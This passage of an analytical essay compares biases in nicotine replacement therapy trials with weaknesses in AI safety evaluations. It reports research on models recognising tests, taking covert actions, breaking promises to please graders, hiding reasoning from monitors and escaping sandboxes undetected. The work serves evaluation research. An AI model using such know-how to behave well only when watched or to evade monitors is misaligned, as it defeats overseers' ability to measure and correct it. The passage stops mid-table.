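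At a placebo quit rate of 10%, that overall correction removes a little under one extra quitter per 100. The apparent gap for over-the-counter NRT is about 3 to 5 per 100, so publication bias of this size could explain only a small part of it. The independent trials showed a substantial benefit before any correction.

Etter and colleagues estimate the corrected benefit at about 5% "attributable" one-year successes. In *How we study quitting smoking*, Chapman treats this as a 5% success rate, and so a 95% failure rate. But attributable successes exclude the people who would have quit with a placebo.

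An asymmetrical funnel plot can have causes other than bias. Small trials, for example, might have given people more support in using the product and so produced larger true effects. Etter and colleagues also suggest that industry trials had more money to spend on getting participants to use NRT properly. If so, the higher odds ratio would be correct for a well-resourced trial, and the extra benefit would come from the difference in conditions rather than from bias. We can't tell from the published odds ratios alone how much each contributed.

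### Fewer quitters in the placebo group

A trial's odds ratio can also rise because the placebo group does worse. In the invented trial in the first section, 160 of 1,000 people quit with NRT and 100 of 1,000 quit with a placebo, an odds ratio of 1.71. If only 80 people in the placebo group had quit, the odds ratio would have been 2.19, even though the same number of people quit with NRT.

*Industry funding and placebo quit rate in clinical trials* (Greene, Taylor and colleagues, 2010), a commentary on Etter's analysis, examined placebo quit rates in 107 trials, 70 of them funded by industry. According to *How we study quitting smoking*, it concluded that industry trials may be designed and conducted in ways that specifically lower placebo quit rates, which makes a significant result more likely. Klemperer and colleagues later found that industry-funded patch trials had larger odds ratios,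 apparently because fewer people in the control groups abstained. They did not report that explanation for gum.

A low placebo quit rate does not prove manipulation, because a company might have recruited more addicted smokers, offered less counselling or defined abstinence more strictly. But if NRT's relative effect is constant, these choices should not change the risk ratio. A higher ratio requires either that something lowers the placebo group's quit rate specifically, or that nicotine really does help more under those conditions.

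Klemperer and colleagues caution that their findings do not show which kind of trial gives more valid results. A trial with little counselling may have a low placebo quit rate and still be closer to the experience of someone who buys patches in a supermarket.

### The claim that the benefit disappears

Etter and colleagues corrected for one bias at a time. Stanley and Massey (2016) tried to correct for several at once in *Evidence of nicotine replacement's effectiveness dissolves when meta-regression accommodates multiple sources of bias*. They used 122 placebo-controlled trials from an earlier version of the Cochrane review and concluded that no statistically significant or practically notable benefit remained. Cochrane, by contrast, estimates that nicotine replacement increases quitting by 50% to 60%.

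Their method, meta-regression, fits an equation to the results of many trials. In simplified form:

log of the effect = a + b × (standard error) + c × (risk of bias)

The standard error measures how imprecise a trial is. Small trials have large standard errors, so a positive b means smaller trials report larger effects. The risk of bias is a rating of weaknesses in the trial's design, such as poor concealment of who will get the real product. The main result is a, the effect the equation predicts for a perfectly precise trial with no risk of bias.

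An invented example shows how much the correction can remove. Suppose trials with a standard error of 0.4 have an average odds ratio of 2.01, and those with a standard error of 0.2 average 1.65. The logs of these ratios are 0.7 and 0.5. A straight line through the two points reaches 0.3 at a standard error of zero, which is an odds ratio of 1.35. If trials with a higher risk of bias also report larger effects, adjusting for that lowers the estimate further.

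No real trial has a standard error of zero, so the estimate depends on extending the line beyond the data. *PET-PEESE Is Not Like Homeopathy* (Simonsohn, 2017) tested a method of this family on simulated sets of 100 studies where the true effect was known. The method gave roughly the right answer when there was no publication bias and sample sizes were spread widely and evenly. But even with no studies missing, it could introduce substantial bias if the studies were all fairly small, if there were more small studies than large ones or the reverse, or if the true effect varied between studies.

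Tom Stanley, who developed the method, had already found that it performs badly in some conditions, including sets of 20 or fewer studies and sets with very inconsistent results. He argues that conventional pooling does even worse in such conditions. Simonsohn found errors outside the conditions Stanley had named. But his simulations used standardised differences between averages, which are common in psychology, rather than ratios of quit rates, and he acknowledges that some of the problems may not carry over to other kinds of data.

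*The R-Index of Nicotine-Replacement-Therapy Studies*, a post on a statistics blog, applies a different check to an earlier analysis by Stanley and Hristos Doucouliagos, who used regression on 42 patch trials to reduce the average benefit from 93% to 22%. The post criticizes the 93% figure because it is a simple average, which gives a tiny trial as much weight as a huge one. Weighting the trials by precision lowers the estimated benefit to 63% with no correction for bias. In the six most precise trials it is 54%, close to Cochrane's figure.

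The post also compares the share of significant results with the share expected from the trials' statistical power. If many disappointing trials had been suppressed, the actual share should be far higher than expected. It was only slightly higher, at 40% against 34%. The post misleadingly describes the six trials as those with more than 80 participants, because it derives sample size with a formula meant for averages. At typical quit rates, a trial precise enough to meet that cutoff would need nearly 600 smokers. This error doesn't affect the 54%, which comes from the most precise trials regardless of their size.

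This reanalysis covers the earlier paper and does not address the risk-of-bias ratings that Stanley and Massey added. Cochrane's reviewers provide some evidence on those ratings, since their estimate hardly changed when they kept only the trials at low risk of bias. The independent trials in Etter's analysis, which had an odds ratio of 1.61 and no sign of missing results, are even harder to reconcile with zero benefit. Stanley and Massey give a good reason to distrust the upper end of the trial estimates, but not to conclude that NRT does nothing.

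*Article Defending Nicotine Replacement Therapy Fails to Disclose Author's Conflict of Interest* (2016), a post on a tobacco policy blog, reports that a journal published a reply to Stanley and Massey with no statement of interests, although the reply's lead author had consulted for many drug companies, including makers of NRT. According to the post, the omission may have been the journal's fault. Readers needed to know about these ties, even though they don't make the reply wrong. *How we study quitting smoking* reports that since 2020 Cochrane has required at least two thirds of a review's authors, including the first and last named, to have no conflicts of interest.

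### Developers as testers of their own models

Etter and colleagues could compare 49 trials with 41 because enough people outside the industry had run trials. Before an AI model is released, nearly all the evidence about it comes from its developer. The company chooses the tests, usually runs them itself, and decides what to include in the system card, which describes the new model and its test results. Its writers are mostly company employees, and no rule like Cochrane's applies to them.

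Outside testers also depend more on the developer than independent tobacco researchers do on the manufacturer. Anyone can buy nicotine gum and run a trial without the manufacturer's permission, but only the developer can provide an unreleased AI model. Even a tester who accepts no money needs the developer's cooperation, and may want it again for the next model.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models, stated in its 2025 reports that it had not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they had given it free access and computing credits. But it disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. The Financial Times also reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the testing period for some new models from months to days, for its own staff as well as outside groups.

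The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popularity, not safety. Users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

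Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody alters a vote. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each rating by 10 points. The highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. A developer could inflate a safety result in the same way by testing many versions of a model, or running many safety tests on one version, and reporting the best score. This bias within the test would make the model look safer than it is.

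It is hard to tell whether developers do this with safety tests, because outsiders rarely know how many tests a company ran. If a company leaves one unfavourable test out of a long document, readers see no sign of it, but they can see when the whole document is missing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, weeks before it published a model card, its equivalent of a system card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

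### When outsiders get a different answer

OpenAI reported in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. OpenAI had paid the research organisation Epoch AI to build the set and had access to most of the questions. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. The two tests used different versions of the model, amounts of computing and selections of problems, so OpenAI's figure was not necessarily false, but it was a poor guide to the product that people could use. The higher figure made the model look more able, not safer.

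Developers have sometimes published outside testers' unfavorable safety findings. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic included that advice in its May 2025 system card and released a later version. That year, Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to cooperate with harmful requests from simulated users. Competitors have an incentive to find fault with each other's models, so the faults they report also need checking.

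None of these cases includes measurements of the same safety property in the same model by both the developer and an independent tester. Calculating how much a developer's involvement changes the result would require many such pairs. No AI study appears to match Etter's design. The nearest is probably *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), by Reuel and colleagues, which compares what developers report at release with what outside evaluators report. It finds that developers cover subjects such as bias thinly, but it compares which subjects each group tests, not whether their results differ.

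An AI version of Etter's study would collect many evaluations of the same property, such as the share of harmful requests that a model answers. It would sort them by who paid, who chose the prompts and who could block publication, since a tester may be independent in only some of these respects. Each comparison would have to use the same version of the model with the same safeguards on. The result could be the developer's harm rate divided by the outside tester's. A ratio below 1 across many models would mean that developers' tests make models look safer.

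A funnel plot would be less useful for AI evaluations than it was for NRT. Small drug trials can mislead by chance, and large ones are expensive. An AI developer can cheaply run 100,000 prompts, which almost eliminates chance error, but the measured harm rate will still be too low if the prompts are easy. The evaluations would all sit near the top of the funnel and could all be wrong in the same direction. Researchers would need to compare the prompts themselves, or have both groups draw them at random from a shared pool.

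Such a study would also need to be large, because Etter and colleagues had 90 trials and still got a p-value just above 0.05. Until someone collects comparable data, we can reasonably expect developers' choices to favour low harm rates, but we have no basis for applying the nicotine figures to AI.

### Training to the test

AI developers can also improve a result by training the model on cases that resemble the test, then running the test again. Drug companies can't do this. A manufacturer can choose favourable volunteers or leave a trial unpublished, but the nicotine in a patch doesn't change in response to the trial.

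Researchers at Anthropic tried this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues. In one test, they put models in fictional dilemmas and measured how often the models misbehaved. Training a model directly on similar cases improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Other kinds of training carried over better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell almost to zero, even though giving advice is different from being in the dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped.

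A better score can therefore mean that the model behaves better in general or only on cases like those in the test, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. Singh and colleagues found something similar with popularity scores. Training a model on Chatbot Arena data more than doubled its win rate on a benchmark designed to resemble the site, but did not help it on a test of general knowledge.

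The effect on the gap depends on what the model has learned. If it has memorised the answers to particular questions, the score is wrong even for new questions of the same type, which is a bias within the test. If it behaves well in every situation that resembles the test, the score is correct for the test's conditions and wrong only when people use the model for something else. New questions of the same type would catch memorisation, but not good behaviour that is limited to situations like the test. To catch that, testers need situations that are unlike those used in training and that the developer has not seen.

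### Registered trials and frozen forecasts

Medicine's main answer to selective reporting is registration. Before a trial starts, the researchers record its plan in a public register, including how many people they will enrol and which outcome they will measure. If the trial is never published, or is published with a different main outcome, other people can notice. Registration became mandatory in many countries after most of the trials in Etter's analysis were done, and Etter and colleagues expected it to reduce publication bias. But registration doesn't guarantee publication because, as *How we study quitting smoking* points out, editors may still prefer trials with clear positive results.

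Journals could enforce registration because researchers wanted to publish in them. AI developers publish system cards on their own websites, so no editor can reject an unregistered test. A developer could still voluntarily register its evaluations before running them, including the tests, the model version, and the prompts or how it will sample them. It could keep the prompts secret and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, so that it could later prove nobody had changed them.

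A frozen forecast goes further than trial registration. Before releasing a model, the developer publishes a prediction of how often it will misbehave once it is in use, and later compares the prediction with what happened. OpenAI has already preregistered such a forecast. Registration only commits researchers to a plan for the trial, so an honest registered trial can still give a poor idea of how well NRT works for people who buy it in shops. A forecast is about ordinary use, so it directly tests whether pre-deployment evaluations predict how the model behaves after release.

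For a fair comparison, the developer has to fix the definition of misbehaviour, the period and the counting method in advance, and publish the outcome even if the forecast fails. It also has to report any change to the model or its safeguards during that period. The weak point is that the developer usually does the counting too. If the same automated checker judges both the test conversations and the real ones, and misses the same kinds of bad answers in each, the forecast can look accurate even though both the predicted and the observed rates are too low. An outside group could check this by reviewing a random sample of the conversations, but only if the developer gave it access.

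## Failed blinding in trials and models that recognise tests

Participants in a trial can work out which treatment they are getting even if the trial has independent funding and a registered plan. If smokers in the placebo group realise that their patches contain no nicotine and become discouraged, the NRT group will do better even if nicotine has no effect. AI testers similarly worry that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would with a real user. The two problems seem similar, but they affect different parts of the gap between test and practice.

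### Why smokers can tell

Someone taking a pill for high cholesterol can't feel whether it is working, but smokers can notice when a placebo patch doesn't relieve their craving. *How we study quitting smoking* explains that they have spent years learning how it feels to run short of nicotine and how quickly a cigarette ends the feeling.

In 2004 Mooney, White and Hatsukami reviewed 73 NRT trials to see how well the blinding had worked. Only 17 of the trials had checked, and in 12 of those, participants guessed their treatment better than chance. According to Simon Chapman's chapter, 63.6% of people on placebo guessed correctly, as did 57% of people on NRT. Only three of the 17 trials adjusted their results for this.

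Those rates are only slightly above the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Participants can guess more accurately when a drug has obvious side effects. Hall, Gorecki and colleagues (2007), in *Belief about Drug Assignment and Abstinence in Treatment of Cigarette Smoking*, studied two trials of nortriptyline, an antidepressant that also helps people stop smoking. Of the participants who answered, 86% of those on the drug believed they had received a real drug, compared with 54% of those on placebo. Nortriptyline often causes a dry mouth, and participants with a dry mouth were much more likely to think they were taking the drug. Consent forms have to describe possible side effects, so participants knew what to look for.

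### How much a correct guess could matter

The number of percentage points that failed blinding adds to the trial's result is the difference between the groups in the share of people who believe they received nicotine, multiplied by how much that belief changes a person's chance of quitting.

In Mooney's review, 57% of the NRT group believed they had nicotine, as did about 36% of the placebo group if everyone who didn't guess placebo guessed nicotine. The difference is roughly 21 percentage points. Suppose believing you have nicotine raises your chance of quitting by 5.5 points, as much as the whole benefit of NRT in the earlier examples. Failed blinding would then add 0.21 × 5.5, or a little over one point, to the measured benefit. For belief alone to produce the full 5.5 points, it would have to raise the quit rate by about 27 points, from 10% to 37%.

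One recent trial found an association of about that size. In *Seeing Through the Blind*, Schnoll, Wileyto and colleagues (2024) asked 175 smokers with current or past depression whether they thought they had been taking varenicline or a placebo. Among people on the same treatment, those who believed they had taken varenicline had 5.91 times the odds of having quit (confidence interval 2.06 to 16.92). An odds ratio of 5.91 would raise a 10% quit rate to about 40%. If belief caused all of that difference, and did the same in NRT trials, failed blinding could account for the entire benefit of NRT. At the bottom of the interval, it would account for a little under two percentage points.

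### Whether belief causes quitting

Schnoll and colleagues asked their question at the end of treatment, when participants already knew whether they had stopped smoking. Someone who has gone weeks without a cigarette has good reason to think the pills were real. The belief may therefore be a result of quitting rather than a cause.

Hall and colleagues suggest that participants worked out which drug they had been given from how well they had done, though they describe their study as "suggestive at best". They asked participants which treatment they thought they had received a year or more after the trials began. Among people who had taken nortriptyline, those who were still smoking at the end of the 12-week treatment were more likely to think they had been on placebo. But beliefs were unrelated to whether people were smoking when they answered. *Perceived drug assignment and treatment outcome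 in smokers given nicotine patch therapy* (2010), a trial with 424 smokers, found much the same pattern. Beliefs recorded at 12 months were related to abstinence at two and six months, but only in the patch group, and were not related to abstinence at 12 months in either group.

If belief alone made people quit, people on placebo who thought they had nicotine should have done better than the rest of the placebo group. Neither study found this for abstinence. The patch study did find a link between belief and relapse in both groups in its analysis of time to relapse, so the evidence is mixed. The results in the treated groups also have a simpler explanation. Some smokers get more relief from the drug than others, and that relief would help them both to quit and to recognise what they were taking.

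This makes it risky to adjust statistically for participants' guesses. Chapman describes a trial of the antidepressant bupropion in which the drug's advantage shrank significantly once the researchers adjusted for them. If people guessed correctly because the drug was working, the adjustment removed part of a real effect.

A better way to separate the effects of belief and nicotine is to control both. In one small experiment, researchers told some smokers that their gum contained nicotine, told others that it was a placebo, and told a third group nothing. Half of each group got nicotine gum. Being told that the gum contained nicotine and actually receiving nicotine each increased the number of days without smoking. Belief can therefore help people stop, at least for a while. But with only 77 smokers divided among six conditions, the experiment provides little evidence about how large the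 effect is or whether it lasts six months.

Trials without a placebo provide a larger-scale check. Everyone in them knows whether they are getting NRT, so if belief mattered a great deal, these trials should show much bigger benefits than placebo-controlled ones. The 2006 meta-analysis *Effectiveness of smoking cessation therapies* pooled 70 NRT trials and found an odds ratio of 1.71 for quitting at one year. The odds ratio was slightly higher, at 1.78, in the 49 trials with a placebo, which implies very roughly 1.5 in the 21 trials without one. Those 21 trials probably differed in other ways too, but they show no sign of a large benefit from knowing that the patch is real.

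Failed blinding is also a poor explanation for the gap between trials and surveys. People who buy nicotine patches know they are getting nicotine, so they get any benefit that comes from knowing. The share of people who believe they are getting nicotine differs by about 21 percentage points between the two groups in a trial, but by close to 100 between people who buy NRT and people who quit with nothing. If this belief helps smokers quit, NRT should do better in ordinary use than in a trial.

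This argument could fail if smokers who realise they are on placebo are disappointed and stop trying, since people who quit unaided have no such disappointment. By the same arithmetic, though, disappointment would have to lower the quit rate nearly four times as much as hope raises it before failed blinding made trials look better than practice. Chapman is right that poor blinding makes trials a less trustworthy measure of what nicotine does, but it probably inflates their results by a point or so and doesn't explain why surveys find a smaller effect.

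### The effect of being watched

Participants who don't know which treatment they are on still know that they are in a trial, and people may change their behaviour because someone is observing them. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect. Historians and psychologists dispute what happened in the factory studies that gave the effect its name, but few doubt that taking part in research can affect behaviour.

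Smoking trials involve a lot of observation. In one varenicline trial that Chapman describes, staff contacted each participant 28 times, 20 of them in person, and gave counselling on 18 of those occasions. Trial teams send thank-you notes and birthday cards to stop people dropping out. The staff are often young researchers whose doctorates depend on the trial, and participants may not want to let them down. *The Global Research Neglect of Unassisted Smoking Cessation* (Chapman and MacKenzie, 2010) lists research attention and this wish to please among the reasons trials typically overstate real-world effectiveness.

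The comparison with placebo removes most of the effect of this attention, although a higher baseline quit rate still makes the absolute gain larger. False claims of success can make NRT look less effective than it is. If the true quit rates are 15.5% and 10%, and another 3 people in every 100 in each group falsely say they have quit, the rates become 18.5% and 13%, and the risk ratio falls from 1.55 to 1.42. False claims exaggerate the benefit only if people who received NRT are more inclined to make them, perhaps because they feel they owe the staff something.

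Most AI safety evaluations have no placebo group, so if a model behaves better because it recognises a test, the result includes all of that improvement.

### Three ways to measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues measured the ability in a 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources into tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

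In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took three measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They ran it on standard tests and compared the results with real ChatGPT conversations, which they call production traffic.

- **Detection when asked.** A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the finished transcript and judged whether it came from a test or from real use.
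- **Unprompted mention.** A monitor read the reasoning that the model wrote before answering and checked whether it had explicitly said it was being evaluated.
- **Reasoning about oversight.** Another monitor looked for any reasoning about the process that checks or scores the model. Williams and colleagues call this metagaming.

| Measure | Traditional evaluations | Production conversations |
|---|---|---|
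| Detection when asked | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Unprompted mention, alignment tests | 1.20% to 26.80% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight, all tests | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |
| Reasoning about oversight, alignment tests | 61.87% to 76.03% | 0.12% |

Alignment tests check for misbehaviour, such as scheming or cheating on a task, rather than ability. The ranges cover different groups of tests.

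The cues behind these detection figures were often crude. The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on format, such as questions phrased like an exam or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that it misclassified as tests came from people doing schoolwork or informally testing the model's abilities.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The detector had the whole transcript and a direct question to answer, while GPT-5.2 had neither during the task. The detector classed nearly all the ability tests as tests, yet Williams and colleagues found no unprompted mention of alignment testing in the model's reasoning on them. Researchers who ask smokers to guess their treatment have the same difficulty, because a participant who had never thought about it will still give an answer.

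The two measures based on written reasoning are closer to what the model was doing at the time, but they can miss recognition that the model never wrote down. GPT-5.2 could therefore have recognised, while taking them, any share of the tests between the low figures for unprompted mention and the high figures for detection.

Realistic material lowers all three measures. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with the model, a method called deployment simulation, each rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in production.

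### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises every test could still behave the same everywhere. As with failed blinding, the distortion from recognition is the difference in how often the model recognises a test in the two settings, multiplied by how much recognition changes its behaviour.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 98.9% of tests and wrongly classifies 5.38% of real conversations as tests, it will misbehave in about 1 in 10,000 test conversations and about 95 in 10,000 real ones. If it recognises only 1.2% of tests and almost never classifies a real conversation as a test, it will misbehave in about 99 in 10,000 test conversations and about 100 in 10,000 real ones, so the test will estimate real misbehaviour almost accurately. The awareness figures from GPT-5.2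 are compatible with either result.

The other quantity, the change in behaviour, is harder to measure. Williams and colleagues report that when the model's reasoning mentioned evaluation or oversight, their monitors flagged an effect on its decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment. But a model's stated reason may have played no part in its choice, just as a smoker may credit the patch after quitting for other reasons. Experiments that change the model's awareness of being tested but keep the task the same provide stronger evidence.

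*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper by Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from the people it works for. Across their tests, the training cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be an alignment test. When the researchers intervened on that reasoning, they found that being aware of a test made the models take fewer covert actions, while being unaware made them take more. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

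Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, describes a different intervention. Researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test as artificial, and suppressed them instead of changing the written reasoning. Misbehaviour increased in some of the tests, though the model still rarely did anything extreme. Suppressing internal activity can disturb a model in other ways, so reduced awareness may not explain the whole increase. Still, models behaved worse when either of these two quite different methods made them less aware of a test.

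Both experiments show that recognising a test can make a difference, but neither gives a correction that testers could apply elsewhere. The effect varies between tests and models, and removing a model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't by itself recreate ordinary use.

Recognising a test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that takes a scenario for fiction might do something it would refuse to do if it thought real people were involved. On tests of ability, a model might deliberately underperform. Schoen's experiments on covert actions suggest that recognising a test makes a model look safer than it is, but they concern only one kind of behaviour.

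### Models that side with their grader

Training can teach models to focus on how they are evaluated. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training reinforces the behaviour that scored well. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what people want, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader scores highly. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell from the model's answers which it has learned.

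Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents about what different people and systems prefer. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise.

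They ran this on two versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both copies faced the same task, so the difference must come from what they had learned from the documents. The later version depended far more on its estimate of what the grader wanted. It would also go against the leadership of the company that built it.

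The same trend appeared in 14 more mundane coding tests, for which the researchers taught models that graders and users preferred different styles, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models followed the grader's preference more often. Training made comparatively little difference when neither of the conflicting preferences was a grader's. In a separate comparison, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

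These o3 versions came from a training run without safety training, and OpenAI did not release them. The released model might have done better. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both copies of the earlier version broke the promise less often after reading documents than before. That would affect the individual rates more than the comparison between copies.

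Højmark and colleagues used documents rather than a simple instruction in the prompt, partly because of evaluation awareness. A capable model that is told what the grader prefers might suspect a trap and do what it thinks the researchers hope to see. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted.

A model may score well on a safety test because it has adopted its developer's aims, or because it expects a grader to approve. The second kind of model could behave badly after release where nobody is checking, or where the checker is easy to fool. It might also keep behaving well for as long as it believes that a monitor is watching. The gap between test results and real-world safety therefore depends partly on what the model believes about supervision after release, and a test before release can't settle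 that.

More training on the test does not reliably fix this problem. If a developer penalises bad behaviour, a model that recognises tests may learn only that graders dislike the behaviour in that setting. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Schoen's team that alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

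### Reasoning that monitors can't read

Much of this evidence depends on models writing down their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues designed tests to reveal when models try to please a grader. In these tests, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took the action that suited the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least some of those actions came with no mention of a grader.

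The problem is growing as models improve. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Some of these changes came faster than the institute had expected. It published the findings in a blog post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, and a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

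One of its experiments measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. A model that can do that much mathematics without showing it could presumably also recognise a test without showing it, since that takes far less work, but the experiment didn't examine this.

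AISI also told models to leave particular things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models leave things out unasked.

These results make a low rate of unprompted mentions less reassuring. If the next model mentions evaluation in 1% of alignment tests instead of 27%, it may be recognising fewer tests, or it may just be writing about them less. Asking the model to identify tests doesn't depend on what it wrote during the task, so testers will probably have to rely on this method more, even though it only measures whether the model can recognise a test, not whether it does so unprompted.

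Hidden reasoning can also distort the results from ordinary use. In another AISI experiment, models tried to break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. If monitors miss more misbehaviour after release than in tests, the gap between test and practice will look smaller than it is.

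### Why the comparison with blinding is only partly right

Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, is closer to the effect of being watched in nicotine trials than to failed blinding. Blinding hides which group a smoker is in, but every smoker is told at the start that they are in a trial.

Failed blinding biases the result of the test itself, whereas a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test produces a result that is accurate for the test's conditions. In the example above, the model misbehaved only once in 10,000 test conversations, and running more of the same prompts would not reveal the 95 cases of misbehaviour in ordinary use. Only testing under different conditions could reveal them.

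Running a new model and its predecessor on the same prompts can partly serve the purpose of a placebo group, since any effect of being tested applies to both. This works only if both models recognise the tests equally often and react the same way. If the newer one is better at spotting tests, or more inclined to please a grader, some of the apparent improvement in safety will be a change in how it responds to testing. The o3 results suggest that this can happen even between two stages of one model's training.

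A smoker in a nicotine trial may also try harder or overstate their success because they are being studied, but the patch itself cannot react. In an AI evaluation, the model being tested can react, and training it to the test may strengthen that reaction. We cannot estimate how large this effect might become from the failures of blinding in old trials.

Hall and colleagues recommend asking trial participants at least twice which treatment they think they have, since an early answer is less likely to depend on how well they have done. Few NRT trials did this, but AI testers could adopt a similar practice by publishing a detection rate beside each safety result. Where they have access to the model's internals, they could also repeat the test while suppressing its awareness of being tested. A harm rate from prompts that the model can identify as tests 99% of the time deserves less weight than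 the same rate from prompts it can't distinguish from ordinary use.

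## Selected smokers and selected prompts

A trial with independent funding and perfect blinding can still mislead if its participants differ from the people who later use the product. In an AI evaluation, the prompts correspond to the participants, and testers often choose prompts very different from an average user's. Such selection probably has a modest effect on the nicotine estimates, but it can change an AI harm rate several hundredfold, usually making the model look more dangerous.

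### Who the trials leave out

Researchers often turn away smokers who might drop out, react badly to a drug or complicate the results. Le Strat, Rehm and colleagues (2011), in *How generalisable to community samples are clinical trial results*, estimated how many smokers this rules out. They reviewed 54 trials of stop-smoking treatments and found 25 different reasons for exclusion. They then applied the 12 most common to 4,962 nicotine-dependent adults in a US national survey. The table gives their results, which *How we study quitting smoking* reproduces.

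| Reason for exclusion | All dependent adults | Those motivated to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes fewer than 10 cigarettes a day | 32% | 34% |
| Not motivated to quit | 18% | 0% |
| Current depression | 17% | 16% |
| High alcohol consumption | 14% | 13% |
| History of bipolar disorder | 10% | 10% |
| Cardiovascular disease | 7% | 7% |
| Pregnancy | 3% | 3% |
| Use of other drugs | 3% | 3% |
| History of psychosis | 2% | 2% |
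| At least one of these | 66% | 59% |

The survey had no information on the other three criteria, such as recent use of psychiatric drugs, so applying all 12 would exclude even more people. But a single trial may use only a few of them. *Inequity in smoking cessation clinical trials testing pharmacotherapies* (Talukder, Lappin and colleagues, 2021) examined how trials handled mental illness. Of 120 NRT trials, 18 excluded everyone with a mental disorder and 42 excluded people with certain disorders. The published accounts of the other 60 did not give enough detail to tell whether they excluded anyone on these grounds.

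Some of these criteria raise a trial's quit rates and others lower them. Smokers with a mental illness tend to find quitting harder, so excluding them raises the quit rate in both groups. Light smokers tend to find quitting easier, so excluding them lowers the rate. Nobody can tell from the 66% figure alone whether a trial's participants were easier or harder to help than other smokers.

### When exclusion changes the result

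Excluding two thirds of smokers distorts the estimate of NRT's effect only if NRT helps them more or less than it helps the smokers in the trial.

Suppose smokers fall into groups, and NRT has the same effect on a given group in the trial as in practice. Call that effect e, the group's share of the trial's participants t, and its share of the people who use NRT in practice p. Adding up over all the groups gives

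T = sum of (t × e)

F = sum of (p × e)

T − F = sum of ((t − p) × e)

As before, T is the true effect under test conditions and F is the true effect in practice. Calculating F from the group effects is called reweighting. If e is the same in every group, the last line equals zero no matter how unusual the trial's participants were, because both sets of shares add up to 1.

EAGLES, a trial that compared the nicotine patch, two other drugs and a placebo in 16 countries, provides real figures for e. *Factors associated with the efficacy of smoking cessation treatments* (West, Evins and colleagues, 2018) analysed its 8,120 participants, about half of whom had a history of psychiatric illness. The table groups participants by a standard dependence score from 0 to 10 and shows how many stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24.

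| Dependence score | Quit with placebo | Quit with patch | Gain in percentage points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
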